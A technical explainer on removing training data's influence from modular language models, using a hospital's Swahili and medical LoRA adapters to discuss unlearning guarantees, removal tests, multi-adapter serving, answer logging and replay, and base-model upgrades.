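*Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* (2026), which concerns image search, defines exact unlearning in a way that engineers can apply to one file at a time. A model has exactly unlearned some data if it depends only on the starting weights, the retained data and the random choices made while training on the retained data. Swapping the deleted data for any other data of the same size would then make no difference. For each file, the hospital's engineers can ask whether it would be the same if the hospital had treated entirely different patients. A Swahili module trained separately on news passes this test, but a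 router tuned on clinical questions does not.

Deleting the medical file therefore removes everything the model learned from the records, provided the base model never saw them and nobody used the module or its output to make any other part. *Separable Expert Architecture* (2026) builds these conditions into a design for personal assistants. It keeps everything specific to a user in one separate file and never changes the shared parts when training on that user's data, so the operator can remove the data's influence by deleting the file. This guarantee ends if the operator ever lets user data change the shared parts.

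Even exact removal covers less than a patient might expect, because the definition takes the starting weights and the retained data as given. If the base model's developers had trained it on the records, the Swahili module would still pass the test. The retained data may also contain the same facts. For example, a discharge letter copied into the billing archive would still be there after the hospital had correctly deleted the medical module.

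### Tracing the records

The influence of the records can survive in the base model, modules trained later, routers, merged copies and text the assistant wrote.

Research on removal often assumes that the base model was not trained on the data to be removed. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024), for example, assumes that deletion requests never concern the pretraining data. This is reasonable for records that never left the hospital, but much less so for web pages or published case reports.

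Merged copies are easy to overlook because engineers create them for speed. The system in *MLUBench* (2026) merges an adapter into a copy of its base model and caches the result to avoid repeating the merge. In the hospital's service, such a cached model would still contain the whole medical update after someone deleted the module's file.

The assistant's own answers are harder to trace. *When Unlearning Fails* (2026) studies networks of AI agents that continue to train on logs of their earlier work. Logs that the operator keeps can be correlated with the deleted data, so later training can restore that data's influence. The proposed remedy scores each log for this risk and withholds the riskiest ones from training. The withheld logs stay on disk and return to training if their scores fall, so the remedy limits their use without deleting them.

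The table applies these routes to the hospital.

| Place | How the records could have reached it | What the engineers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Its developers trained on them | Check whether the base was published before the hospital created the records |
| Swahili module | It trained after the medical module, or jointly with it | Keep it if the data record shows it was finished first; otherwise retrain it |
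| Router | Engineers tuned it on clinical questions, or it stores samples of the records | Delete the medical entry and refit the rest without the records |
| Merged and cached models | Engineers added the medical update to the base weights | Delete them and rebuild from the original base and the Swahili file |
| Checkpoints and backups | They contain earlier versions of the module | Delete them, including any kept for an audit of the training |
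| Saved answers | The assistant wrote them with the medical module on | Keep them out of all later training |

With two independently trained LoRA modules and a fixed rule for switching them on, the hospital should find problems only in the last three rows.

### AdapterSwap: blocking and retraining one adapter

In *AdapterSwap*, Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of removal with LoRA modules, also using a hospital as their motivating example. They wanted to keep some staff from using certain data and to delete documents later without retraining everything. They trained one LoRA adapter on web pages from each of 21 sites, and did this for four base models with about seven billion parameters each. A retriever compares each query with samples from every site and picks the most relevant adapter that the user may access.

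The researchers measured what an adapter had learned by giving the model the first half of a page and computing its perplexity on the second half. A perplexity of 1.9 means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 53% (1 divided by 1.9). At a perplexity of 28.2, that probability is about 3.5%.

| Base model | Correct adapter | Retriever's first choice | Retriever's top two, averaged | First choice with the correct adapter blocked | Correct adapter, retrained without the pages |
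|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 2.9 | 4.2 | 14.4 | 16.1 | 13.4 |
| Gemma | 1.7 | 3.1 | 588 | 68.0 | 25.8 |
| Llama-2 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 19.5 | 15.2 | 11.9 |
| Mistral | 1.4 | 1.9 | 34.8 | 28.2 | 15.4 |

On Mistral, blocking the correct adapter raised perplexity from 1.9 to 28.2. Averaging the retriever's top two adapters raised it to 34.8, although the correct adapter was one of the two for 88% of pages. Mixing in a second adapter also did more damage than removing the correct one on Gemma and Llama-2. An auditor who looked only at perplexity could therefore have concluded that a site's adapter was gone while the system was still using it.

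The 28.2 score also comes from a model using an adapter for another site, which the retriever chose when the correct one was blocked. That adapter may have made the predictions worse than the base model's own. The published comparisons do not include the base model alone, so they do not show how much of the rise came from losing the right adapter and how much from using a wrong one.

The last column reports the deletion experiment, in which Fleshman and colleagues removed pages from an adapter's training data, retrained the adapter and tested it on those pages. On Mistral, perplexity rose from 1.4 to 15.4. The original adapter had trained on its pages ten times and nearly memorised them, while the retrained one could not continue the removed pages. It still scored better than a blocked adapter, which had a perplexity of 28.2, probably because it had learned the site's style and subjects from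 other pages.

Retraining an adapter without certain pages guarantees that it doesn't contain them, whatever its perplexity on those pages. But the guarantee doesn't extend to the base models, which were trained on large collections of web text that may well have included the same pages. Fleshman and colleagues did not check this. It would have helped to compare the deleted pages with pages from the same site that no adapter had ever been trained on. If those also had a perplexity of about 15, the deleted pages would look like pages the system had never been trained on.

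The retriever uses linear discriminant analysis to find the directions that best separate all the sites' samples at once, so one site's samples affect how it places the others. If a deletion request covers samples used to fit the retriever, the operator also has to refit all of it, which takes little compute. Fleshman and colleagues rejected an earlier method, AdapterFusion, partly because it trains an attention mechanism to combine several adapters, and the resulting dependence between them prevents efficient removal.

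### Removing one patient's record

Retraining one adapter took up to 80 times less computation than training on the whole collection. The hospital could use the same idea within its medical module, so that one patient's request for erasure would not require retraining on all the other 39,999 records. The standard method is SISA, which splits the data into separate shards and trains one model on each. Engineers divide each shard into slices and save a checkpoint after training on each slice. To remove a record, they return to the last checkpoint before its slice and retrain from there without the record.

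*Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes SISA as impractical for language models because storing, retraining and running so many of them takes too much storage and computation. Small modules need less of both, since all the shards can share one frozen base. The hospital could split its 40,000 records into 20 shards of 2,000 and train a LoRA module on each. One request would then require retraining one module on a twentieth of the data.

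The saving shrinks quickly when several requests arrive together. If ten patients in random shards ask for erasure, the expected number of affected shards is

20 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰) ≈ 8

With 50 patients, it is between 18 and 19, so the engineers would have to retrain almost everything.

More shards would reduce the work needed for each removal request. But in *SAFE*, which applies sharded adapters to image recognition, Dukler, Bowman and colleagues (2023) point out that more shards also increase the computation needed to run the system and lower its accuracy, because no module learns from patterns that appear only across shards. If a rare drug reaction had one case in each of 20 shards, each module would be trained on only one example.

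Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues wanted to avoid interrupting the service for retraining. Their method, S³T, assigns slices of a shard to different layers of one LoRA module:

1. Train the LoRA matrices in the model's last layer on slice 1, with those in all other layers switched off.
2. Freeze them, and train the matrices in the second-last layer on slices 1 and 2.
3. Continue down the model, adding one slice at each stage.
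4. If someone in slice 3 asks for erasure, switch off the matrices trained at stage 3 and all later stages.

The matrices from the first two stages never depended on slice 3, so the remaining module is identical to one trained only on slices 1 and 2. No retraining is necessary, but the module also loses whatever it learned from later slices, and a request to remove data from slice 1 switches off the whole module.

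To limit this loss, the engineers train several copies of the module with the slices in different orders. Suppose there are four slices, all equally likely to receive a request. With one order, an average of 1.5 slices remain usable after one request. With four copies, in the orders 1234, 4123, 3412 and 2341, each slice comes last in one copy, so after one request there is always a copy with three usable slices. After requests from two different slices, the average is 0.67 usable slices with one order and 1.67 in the best of the four copies. If some patients are more likely than others to withdraw, the engineers can put their records in the last slices.

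The hospital could also alter the finished module instead of retraining it. *MAAT* (2026) describes a method for unmerged LoRA modules. The method trains the module to do worse on the records to be forgotten, removes or reverses the parts of the update most associated with them, and then repairs the damage using the retained data. This may take much less computation than retraining, but the altered module is still derived from one that the deleted record influenced, so the hospital would have to rely on tests for evidence of removal.

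### FlexOlmo: removing a whole expert

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, applied the same principle to much larger parts. Their system is a *mixture of experts*, in which each layer has several alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. These are full-size networks with billions of parameters, where LoRA modules may have only millions. The system was designed for organisations that want to contribute to a shared model without handing over their data:

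1. The developers train a public model with seven billion parameters on a trillion tokens of public web text.
2. Each data owner copies the public model's feed-forward networks and trains the copy on its own data. The original networks stay active beside the copy, and they and the attention layers stay frozen.
3. The owner also trains one row of the router, rᵢ, which starts as the average embedding (a list of numbers representing a text's content) of 1,000 of its documents.
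4. The developers put all the experts into one model and stack the rows into a single router.

For a token with hidden state x, expert i receives the score rᵢ · x plus a bias, and the highest-scoring experts process the token. To remove an owner's data, the operator deletes that owner's expert and its row rᵢ. The other experts and rows were trained without the deleted ones and do not change.

The row has to be removed because it also carries information about the data. *MetaMoE* (2026) notes that a row set to the average of the private embeddings reveals that average to anyone who has the model, and proposes mixing in public documents to obscure it. The fewer documents the owner averages, the more each one affects the result.

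Shi and colleagues state that removing a module guarantees complete removal of its dataset. This assumes that the public model never trained on that dataset. In their experiment, they used a classifier to take news articles and creative writing out of the public web collection, and treated these texts as privately owned. Deleting the news expert removes the influence of the news articles the classifier found, but any it missed would still have influenced the public model.

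The guarantee also holds only if nobody tuned the router afterwards, which Shi and colleagues offer as an optional step. In that step, each owner trains a classifier to recognise public documents that resemble its private ones, and the developers use the selected documents to tune all the router's rows together. The private news articles would then have influenced which text was used to adjust the rows for mathematics, code and every other expert. Deleting the news expert and its row would not remove that influence, although it is probably slight. Tuning the router raised the average score across ten types of test only from 51.3 to 52.4, so an operator who may have to delete data can skip it without losing much performance.

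Shi and colleagues tested opting out by removing the news expert. The system got worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks barely changed. This is good evidence that the other experts did not depend on the news expert. The experiment is a weak test of what removal takes away, because the public model could already write news well, scoring 76.0 without any expert compared with 80.7 for the full system. Removing the mathematics expert would have been more revealing, since the public model scored 8.2 on mathematics and the full system scored 48.5.

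### Two successors

Systems that build on FlexOlmo have improved its performance or reduced its size, but these changes affect removal. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, found that freezing all the shared layers did not work when they trained experts to follow instructions and use tools. Their expert for calling outside software scored 20.3 on tool use with these layers frozen, hardly better than the 19.6 without any such training. It scored 46.4 when they also trained the word embeddings and output layer.

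BAR, the method developed by Morrison and colleagues, lets each expert change some of the shared layers, then averages the changed versions when it combines the experts. It also trains the router on examples from every domain. Deleting one expert would therefore leave its data's influence in the averaged layers and the router. If the developers had kept each expert's own version of the shared layers, they could average the remaining versions and retrain the router without retraining any other expert. Morrison and colleagues tested adding and upgrading experts, but not removing one.

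Their results still show why the choice of comparison system matters. The original model scored 51.3 on safety tests. It scored 74.9 with experts for mathematics, code and tool use added, and 94.0 with a safety expert as well. The score to expect after deleting the safety expert is therefore 74.9, and someone who expected 51.3 would wrongly suspect that some of its influence had survived. The other experts probably raised the score because they had also trained on general instruction data.

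In *FlexMoRE*, Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) made FlexOlmo's experts more like the hospital's modules. They subtracted the public expert's weights from each FlexOlmo expert's and kept only a low-rank approximation of the difference, much like a LoRA update. This cut the system from 33.27 to 10.75 billion parameters and raised the average score from 45.5 to 47.2. An operator who deletes one of these compressed experts also has to delete the full-size expert it came from.

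Pirchert and colleagues suggest that future work use one full-size expert per language and one low-rank expert per domain. An operator could then delete a medical expert without changing the Swahili one. Deleting the Swahili expert would be harder if the medical expert were attached to it, because a low-rank expert stores only a difference from its base and does not work without that base.

### Why lower accuracy doesn't prove removal

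A change inside the model can lower accuracy without removing any information from the system, just as a filter on clinical questions removes none. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, describes a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged and inserts a small adapter, which multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix U. U starts as the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and training alters it until the model no longer responds properly to the data it is supposed to forget. Anyone who removes the adapter gets the original model back, with all its information.

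*BLADE* (2026), which uses LoRA modules for the same purpose, counts this as a practical benefit because an operator can undo a mistake. It is a serious drawback for a hospital with a duty to erase records, since their influence on the stored weights would be unchanged.

### Tests of removal

The strongest check is to compare file hashes, which doesn't require asking the model any questions. If the engineers stored hashes of the base model and the Swahili module before they first used the clinical records, they can compute the hashes again after the deletion. Matching hashes mean the files are identical, so training on the records cannot have changed them. This check can't rule out that the base model was exposed to the records earlier or that forgotten copies remain elsewhere.

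A retrained part has no earlier version to match, so the engineers need a reference system trained without the records. They should train several with different random seeds, because scores vary by chance. Suppose five reference systems answer between 57% and 60% of clinical questions correctly. A score of 58% for the hospital's system would be consistent with removal, and 66% would be suspicious. *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* points out that two procedures can both ignore the deleted data and still produce different models, so a small mismatch with one reference doesn't prove that the records still influence the system.

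An extraction test checks whether the system can still reproduce the records. Shi and colleagues ran one on the full FlexOlmo system and two other models. They took 10,000 documents from the mathematics data, gave each model the first 32 tokens of each document and had it write ten continuations. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. A model trained on the mathematics data reproduced 1.6% of the documents, and FlexOlmo with its mathematics expert reproduced 0.7%. The public model reproduced 0.1% although it was not trained on the dataset, apparently because some openings have an obvious continuation. The target after a removal is therefore the reference system's rate, which may not be zero. Shi and colleagues did not repeat the test with the mathematics expert removed.

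*Membership inference* can detect weaker traces. The engineers compute the system's prediction error on records used to train the medical module and on similar records that were not, then check whether the error is lower on the training records. They can summarise the result as an AUC, where 0.5 is chance. Both sets of records should come from the same wards and years, or the test may instead detect a change in how doctors write. Running the same test on the reference system would expose that problem.

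The average can hide the most serious cases. Suppose the system has memorised 1% of the training records and has no trace of the rest. Even if the test ranks every memorised record above all the unused ones, the AUC is only

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505

With 1,000 records in each group, chance moves the AUC by about 0.013, so the engineers would not notice a smaller shift. They should therefore also check the records with the lowest error. The ten lowest would all come from the training set by chance only about one time in a thousand.

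*Relearning speed* can reveal information that remains in the system but no longer appears in its output. The engineers train a new module on half of the deleted records, once on the hospital's system and once on the reference, and measure how quickly the error falls on the other half. They measure on the other half because any model improves on the text it is training on. If the reference takes 400 steps to reach a certain error and the hospital's system takes 150, some of the deleted records' influence has probably survived. The engineers must delete the new modules afterwards, because these contain the records too.

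Extraction, membership and relearning tests all use the records that the hospital has to give up. The hospital should plan these tests while it still has the right to use the data, or ask whether the records' owner can run them. Passing every test wouldn't prove removal, because each detects only one kind of trace.

The engineers also have to check for damage to the remaining modules. If they trained the two modules independently, deletion leaves the Swahili-only configuration, whose scores they already have. Otherwise, they should test the remaining system on ordinary Swahili conversation, medical questions and refusing dangerous requests, and compare it with a system that never had the medical module. If the hospital's Swahili module does worse than one trained alone, it has probably adjusted to the medical module, as Kunz and Holmström's task adapter had to its language adapter, and the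 engineers will have to retrain it too.

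## Running separate modules in a deployed service

To explain an answer or delete a module, the hospital relies on what its running service recorded. Its engineers can merge the Swahili and medical updates into the base weights before the service starts, or keep them separate and apply them to each question as it arrives. Merged weights run slightly faster, but separate modules need less memory, and the operator can switch one off for a single question.

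### Merged weights or request-time modules

A merged model requires as much computation per token as the base model. But the hospital would need a merged model for every combination it uses: Swahili alone for general questions, medicine alone for staff who write English summaries, and both for patients' medical questions. At 16 bits per weight, an eight-billion-parameter model takes about 16 GB, so three merged copies take about 48 GB. A rank-16 module covering the 224 matrices usually adapted in Llama 3.1 8B takes about 84 MB, so one base model and two separate modules take only about 16.2 GB.

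If the engineers recorded how they built each merged model and stored its hash, they can identify the modules behind an answer. To switch off the medical module for one question, though, they have to load a different model. If the server instead applies modules at request time, each request specifies which ones to use, and the server computes the base model's and the modules' terms separately. The operator can log the choice and later repeat the question with one module off. Neither arrangement directly shows how much each module contributed, because the modules' effects interact.

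### One base, many modules

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the graphics processor (GPU) has to read the model's weights from memory. Reading them takes about as long for one user as for many, so servers process many users' tokens together in a batch. *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) measured 11 milliseconds for one step with a single short request and 13 milliseconds with 32. Running that step separately for each of the 32 requests would take 352 milliseconds.

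Batching works only if the requests use the same weights, so merged copies divide the users into smaller, less efficient batches. *Punica* is a server that avoids this by computing W₀x and sBAx separately. At each adapted matrix it works as follows:

1. Multiply the hidden states of all current requests by W₀ in one operation, whichever modules the requests use.
2. Group the requests by module, and multiply each group by its own A and then its own B.
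3. Add the two results for each request and continue.

Step 2 is the difficult one because, as *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) notes, an ordinary batched multiplication cannot include different users' modules. Chen and colleagues therefore wrote a GPU program that can. Their system handled 12 times as many requests as existing servers and added about 2 milliseconds per token. Copying a module from main memory to the GPU also took about 2 milliseconds, so a server doesn't need to keep every module on the GPU.

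*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) uses the same division for much larger collections of modules. Its server keeps them all in main memory and uses the queue to predict which ones the next batch will need. On the GPU, modules share a pool of memory with the cache of intermediate results for the text so far. The table gives requests per second on one GPU with 80 GB of memory.

| Base model and number of modules | Request-time modules (S-LoRA) | Separate merged copies | One module at a time (PEFT library) |
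|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 5 modules | 8.05 | 2.04 | 0.88 |
| 7 billion, 100 modules | 7.99 | Out of memory | 0.25 |
| 7 billion, 2,000 modules | 7.61 | Out of memory | Not tested |
| 13 billion, 2 modules | 4.49 | 3.83 | 0.54 |

S-LoRA slowed by only about 5% when the number of modules rose from five to 2,000, because the number active in any one batch stays small. The last column overstates how much switching slows a server, since the PEFT library also lacked other optimisations. In a fairer test, Sheng and colleagues changed their own server to merge one module at a time and switch when requests for another built up. Merging was faster with one module but slower with more than two.

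The hospital has only a few combinations, so it is closest to the bottom row, where request-time modules were 17% faster than merged copies. Memory and the ability to switch a module off are better reasons than speed to keep the files separate.

In 2023, Sheng and colleagues had to merge modules to run them on vLLM, a popular open-source server, because it did not yet support LoRA. vLLM now supports LoRA, and according to its documentation page *LoRA Adapters*, a request selects a module by name and the server processes it alongside requests for the base model or other modules. Operators limit the number and rank of the modules, and setting the rank limit too high wastes memory.

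One restriction matters a great deal to the hospital: vLLM currently allows only one LoRA module per prompt. The engineers can still apply both updates by packing them into one file. They place the two B matrices side by side and stack the two A matrices, with each scaling factor multiplied into its B:

[s_L B_L  s_D B_D] × [A_L ; A_D] = s_L B_L A_L + s_D B_D A_D

Packing the language and domain modules into one file gives exactly the sum of their updates, without the cross terms that come from adding their thin matrices. Two rank-16 modules make one rank-32 module of 168 MB. Anyone who knows where the first module ends can split the file again, which is impossible with merged base weights. But the packed file contains another copy of the medical module, so the hospital has to delete it along with the original.

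The llama.cpp server, another open-source program, can apply several modules to one request. According to *server : allow using LoRA adapters per-request (#10994)*, a request can list each module with its own scale, and any module not listed gets a scale of zero. This suits the hospital's arrangement better, but the server does not batch requests with different settings together, so it may run more slowly.

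### Why subtracting an update may not restore the base

Some operators merge a module into the base model, serve its requests, then subtract its update before merging the next. Because computers round the numbers they store, subtraction may not restore the base exactly, as it would in exact arithmetic. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps eight significant binary digits, or between two and three decimal digits. The invented weights below show the effect of rounding to three significant decimal digits after every step.

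| Original weight | Update | Exact sum | Stored after merging | Stored after subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.523 | 0.00418 | 0.52718 | 0.527 | 0.523 |
| 0.523 | 0.0002 | 0.5232 | 0.523 | 0.523 |
| 0.996 | 0.0272 | 1.0232 | 1.02 | 0.993 |
| 0.00123 | 0.0456 | 0.04683 | 0.0468 | 0.00120 |

The weight of 0.996 doesn't come back because merging pushes it above 1, where three digits allow steps of 0.01 instead of 0.001. The smallest weight loses its last digit in the same way, because merging makes it large enough that the computer has to store it more coarsely. The update of 0.0002, by contrast, disappears during merging. A merged model can therefore differ slightly from the one the engineers tested with separate files. The rounding is far coarser with four-bit weights.

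These errors are usually tiny, but they can build up over many swaps, and even one changed weight gives the base file a different hash. They also depend on the medical update, so a base restored by subtraction still contains a little information about the clinical records. The engineers should keep the original base file and reload it.

### A log entry for one answer

Suppose a patient asks in Swahili how many tablets to take. A useful log entry might look like the one below, which has invented values and shortened hashes.

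| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Base model | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 16-bit, hash 9f2c |
| Swahili module | Version 3, hash 41be, rank 16, s = 2 |
| Medical module | Version 7, hash c07d, rank 16, s = 2 |
| Packed file | Hash 5ea8, rank 32, s = 1 |
| Router decision | Rule 5: Swahili and a medical topic detected, both modules on |
| Prompt template | Version 12, hash e310 |
| Generation settings | Temperature 0, at most 300 tokens |
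| Server | Software version, GPU type, matrices adapted, batch-invariant mode on |
| Text | Full prompt and answer, held with the patient's records |

A version name alone may not identify a module's weights, because an option in vLLM replaces the weights while keeping the name. Two requests for "medical" on the same morning could therefore use different files. The hash distinguishes them, provided the server computes it from the weights it has loaded. vLLM's documentation also warns that loading modules while the server runs is a security risk, and advises against it in production outside an isolated, fully trusted environment. The hospital has only a few files, so it can load them all at startup.

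The same file can also behave differently under different settings. Halving s halves the update. Another vLLM setting restricts modules to chosen matrices across the whole server, and choosing only the attention output matrices would switch off the updates to 192 of the 224 matrices in this model. The prompt template, the fixed instructions around the patient's question, can affect the answers as much as a module does. If someone deleted the line "Reply in the patient's language", the assistant might start answering in English, and the engineers could easily blame the medical module.

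The service should record both the router's decision and the modules the server applied, because the two can differ. For example, in models that accept sound or images, vLLM can switch on a default module for each type of input. If a prompt contains two types with different default modules, the server applies neither.

The log has to include the full text of each question because nobody can replay a question from its hash. That makes the log another store of patient data, with its own deletion date. After the text is deleted, the remaining fields still show which modules were on, but the hospital can no longer replay the question.

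### Replaying the answer with one module off

To find out whether the medical module affected the tablet answer, the engineers can proceed as follows:

1. Load the files whose hashes match the log and start with an empty cache, since cached results from the original run already include the medical module's effects.
2. Fix the router's decision, so that it can't substitute another module.
3. Run the request unchanged and check that the answer matches the log.
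4. Run it again with the Swahili file in place of the packed one, changing nothing else.

Step 3 can fail even when every setting is right. At temperature 0, the model always chooses the most likely token, but LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the same prompt can still produce different answers, mainly because the server batches it with different numbers of other requests. The batch size can change the order in which the GPU adds numbers, and rounding makes the order matter. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, but adding the two 0.004s together first and then adding 1.00 gives 1.01. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a small rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice.

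vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a mode that makes answers independent of batch size and order. Among other changes, it adds up part of the LoRA computation in a fixed order. The mode is still in beta and may slow the server. Its developers have tested it on Llama 3.1, though the hospital should check it with its own modules. It has to be on when the patient asks the question, because switching it on only for the replay can't reproduce an answer from the default mode. Without it, the engineers can run each configuration perhaps 20 times and compare how often each dose appears.

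If step 3 reproduces the logged answer of two tablets and step 4 gives one tablet, the medical module was necessary for that answer in this system, with this prompt and these settings. The engineers can learn more by feeding the logged answer back into both configurations, token by token, and recording the probability each assigns to the next token. If the token "two" had a probability of 80% with the module and 30% without it, the module had a large effect at that point. Using the same logged text for both keeps the probabilities comparable, whereas two separately generated answers stop being comparable once they differ by a word.

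The replay would not prove that the dose came from the clinical records, because the module might only have brought out information already in the base model. An unchanged answer would not prove that the module had no effect, either. Running the other two configurations as well would show whether the answer needed both modules or only one. But no replay can identify which patient's record mattered, because switching off the module removes the effect of every record at once.

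Deleting a module also makes it impossible to fully replay earlier answers. If a patient complains about a dose after the hospital has deleted the medical module, engineers can still run the question without it, but they can't reproduce the original answer. The hospital should finish any open investigations before deleting the module, if its obligations allow it to wait.

### Apple's adapters

Apple has used LoRA modules, which it calls adapters, on phones and computers. *Introducing Apple's On Device and Server Foundation Models*, a set of personal notes, quotes Apple's 2024 description of a base model with about three billion parameters. A rank-16 adapter for this model typically took up tens of megabytes, and the device loaded, cached and swapped adapters to suit the task. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a framework that let app developers train their own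 adapters.

Each of these adapters takes up about 160 MB, and complex tasks need at least 5,000 pairs of prompts and responses, according to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*. It lists making the model a subject-matter expert as one reason to train an adapter, and an adapter trained for this purpose is close to a domain module. The process has no separate stage for a language, so it differs from the hospital's two-module arrangement.

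Each version of the training toolkit contains the files for one version of the base model, and developers have to train an adapter for each toolkit version. Apple now says version 26.0.0 is the last and is not compatible with iOS 27, macOS 27 or later systems. In *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer asked about a version for the new systems and was told "we're no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27". Apple still uses adapters itself. When it introduced its 2026 models, it described an image model that runs on its servers and has specialised adapters for editing photos and images.

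Developers had little control over when the on-device model changed, because it changes when a person updates the device. Apple's *Foundation Models updates* lists a new model with iOS 26.4 in February 2026 and another with iOS 27. It tells developers to test their prompts again but doesn't mention adapters, and the toolkit page lists one toolkit for all of iOS 26. The two pages leave it unclear whether an adapter trained before February suits the model in iOS 26.4.

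### What a base upgrade involves

A module is a correction to particular weights, so it goes out of date when those weights change. For example, suppose a weight is 1.00 in the old base model and should be 1.20 for medical questions, so training gives the module an update of 0.20. If the new base model was trained on more medical text, the same weight might already be 1.15. Adding the old update would then give 1.35, which is further from 1.20 than 1.15 is. The right update is now 0.05, and finding it requires training the module again.

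An old module may still load on a new base model and produce fluent text, as the Llama 3 module did on Llama 3.1, so a successful load is no evidence that the module works. If the new base has layers of a different size, the old module won't fit.

The hospital's engineers would have to retrain both modules and inspect them again, because the old reports cover the previous updates and base model. They would also have to repeat the four-configuration test and the safety tests in Swahili, and refit any router that relies on the model's hidden states. Helper models also need retraining and inspection. For example, Apple's toolkit lets developers train a small draft model for each adapter to speed up its answers. The draft model is trained on the same data as the adapter, so a developer who had to erase that data would need to delete the draft model too.

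Retraining the medical module requires the clinical records. If the hospital no longer has them, or has lost the right to use them, it can either keep the old base or give up the module. The engineers also have to check the new base's publication date, because its developers may have trained it after the hospital created the records.

Unlike Apple's developers, the hospital chooses its own base and can postpone the change. It can keep the old system running until the new modules pass their tests, but this takes about 16 GB of extra memory. To replay answers from before the upgrade, it also has to keep the old base and modules on disk.

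### Public evidence from production

Very little public evidence exists on audits of separate language and domain modules in production. Apple's toolkit page advises developers to evaluate their adapters for every model version and to test them for safety, but it contains no results. When Apple presented its 2026 models, it reported human ratings for whole models and for features such as dictation, but not for individual adapters.

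The serving experiments don't fill this gap, because Sheng and colleagues and Chen and colleagues measured speed and memory, not whether an operator could trace an answer. The "real" traffic in the S-LoRA tests came from a website that offers different language models, not LoRA modules, and the researchers treated each model as if it were a module.

None of these sources describes a live service that combines a language module with a domain module, or reports how switching off either module affected its answers. A hospital that ran such a service could score each configuration on a separate test set and publish the results without releasing its patients' questions.
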